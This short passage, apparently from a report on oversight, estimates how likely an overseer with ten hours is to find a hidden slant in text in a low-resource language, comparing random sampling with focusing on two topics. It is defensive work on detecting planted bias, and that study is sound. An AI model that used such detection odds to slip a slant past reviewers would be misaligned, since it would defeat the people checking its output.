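In many languages, even 50 hours is optimistic. With ten hours for the search, the overseer could read 250 random sentences and about eight on each of the six topics, and would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding either slant. Cutting the list to two topics, with 25 sentences each, raises the chance to 89 per cent if the slant is in one of them. With so few hours, spending one asking speakers of the language which subjects they would worry about may help more than reading another 30 sentences.
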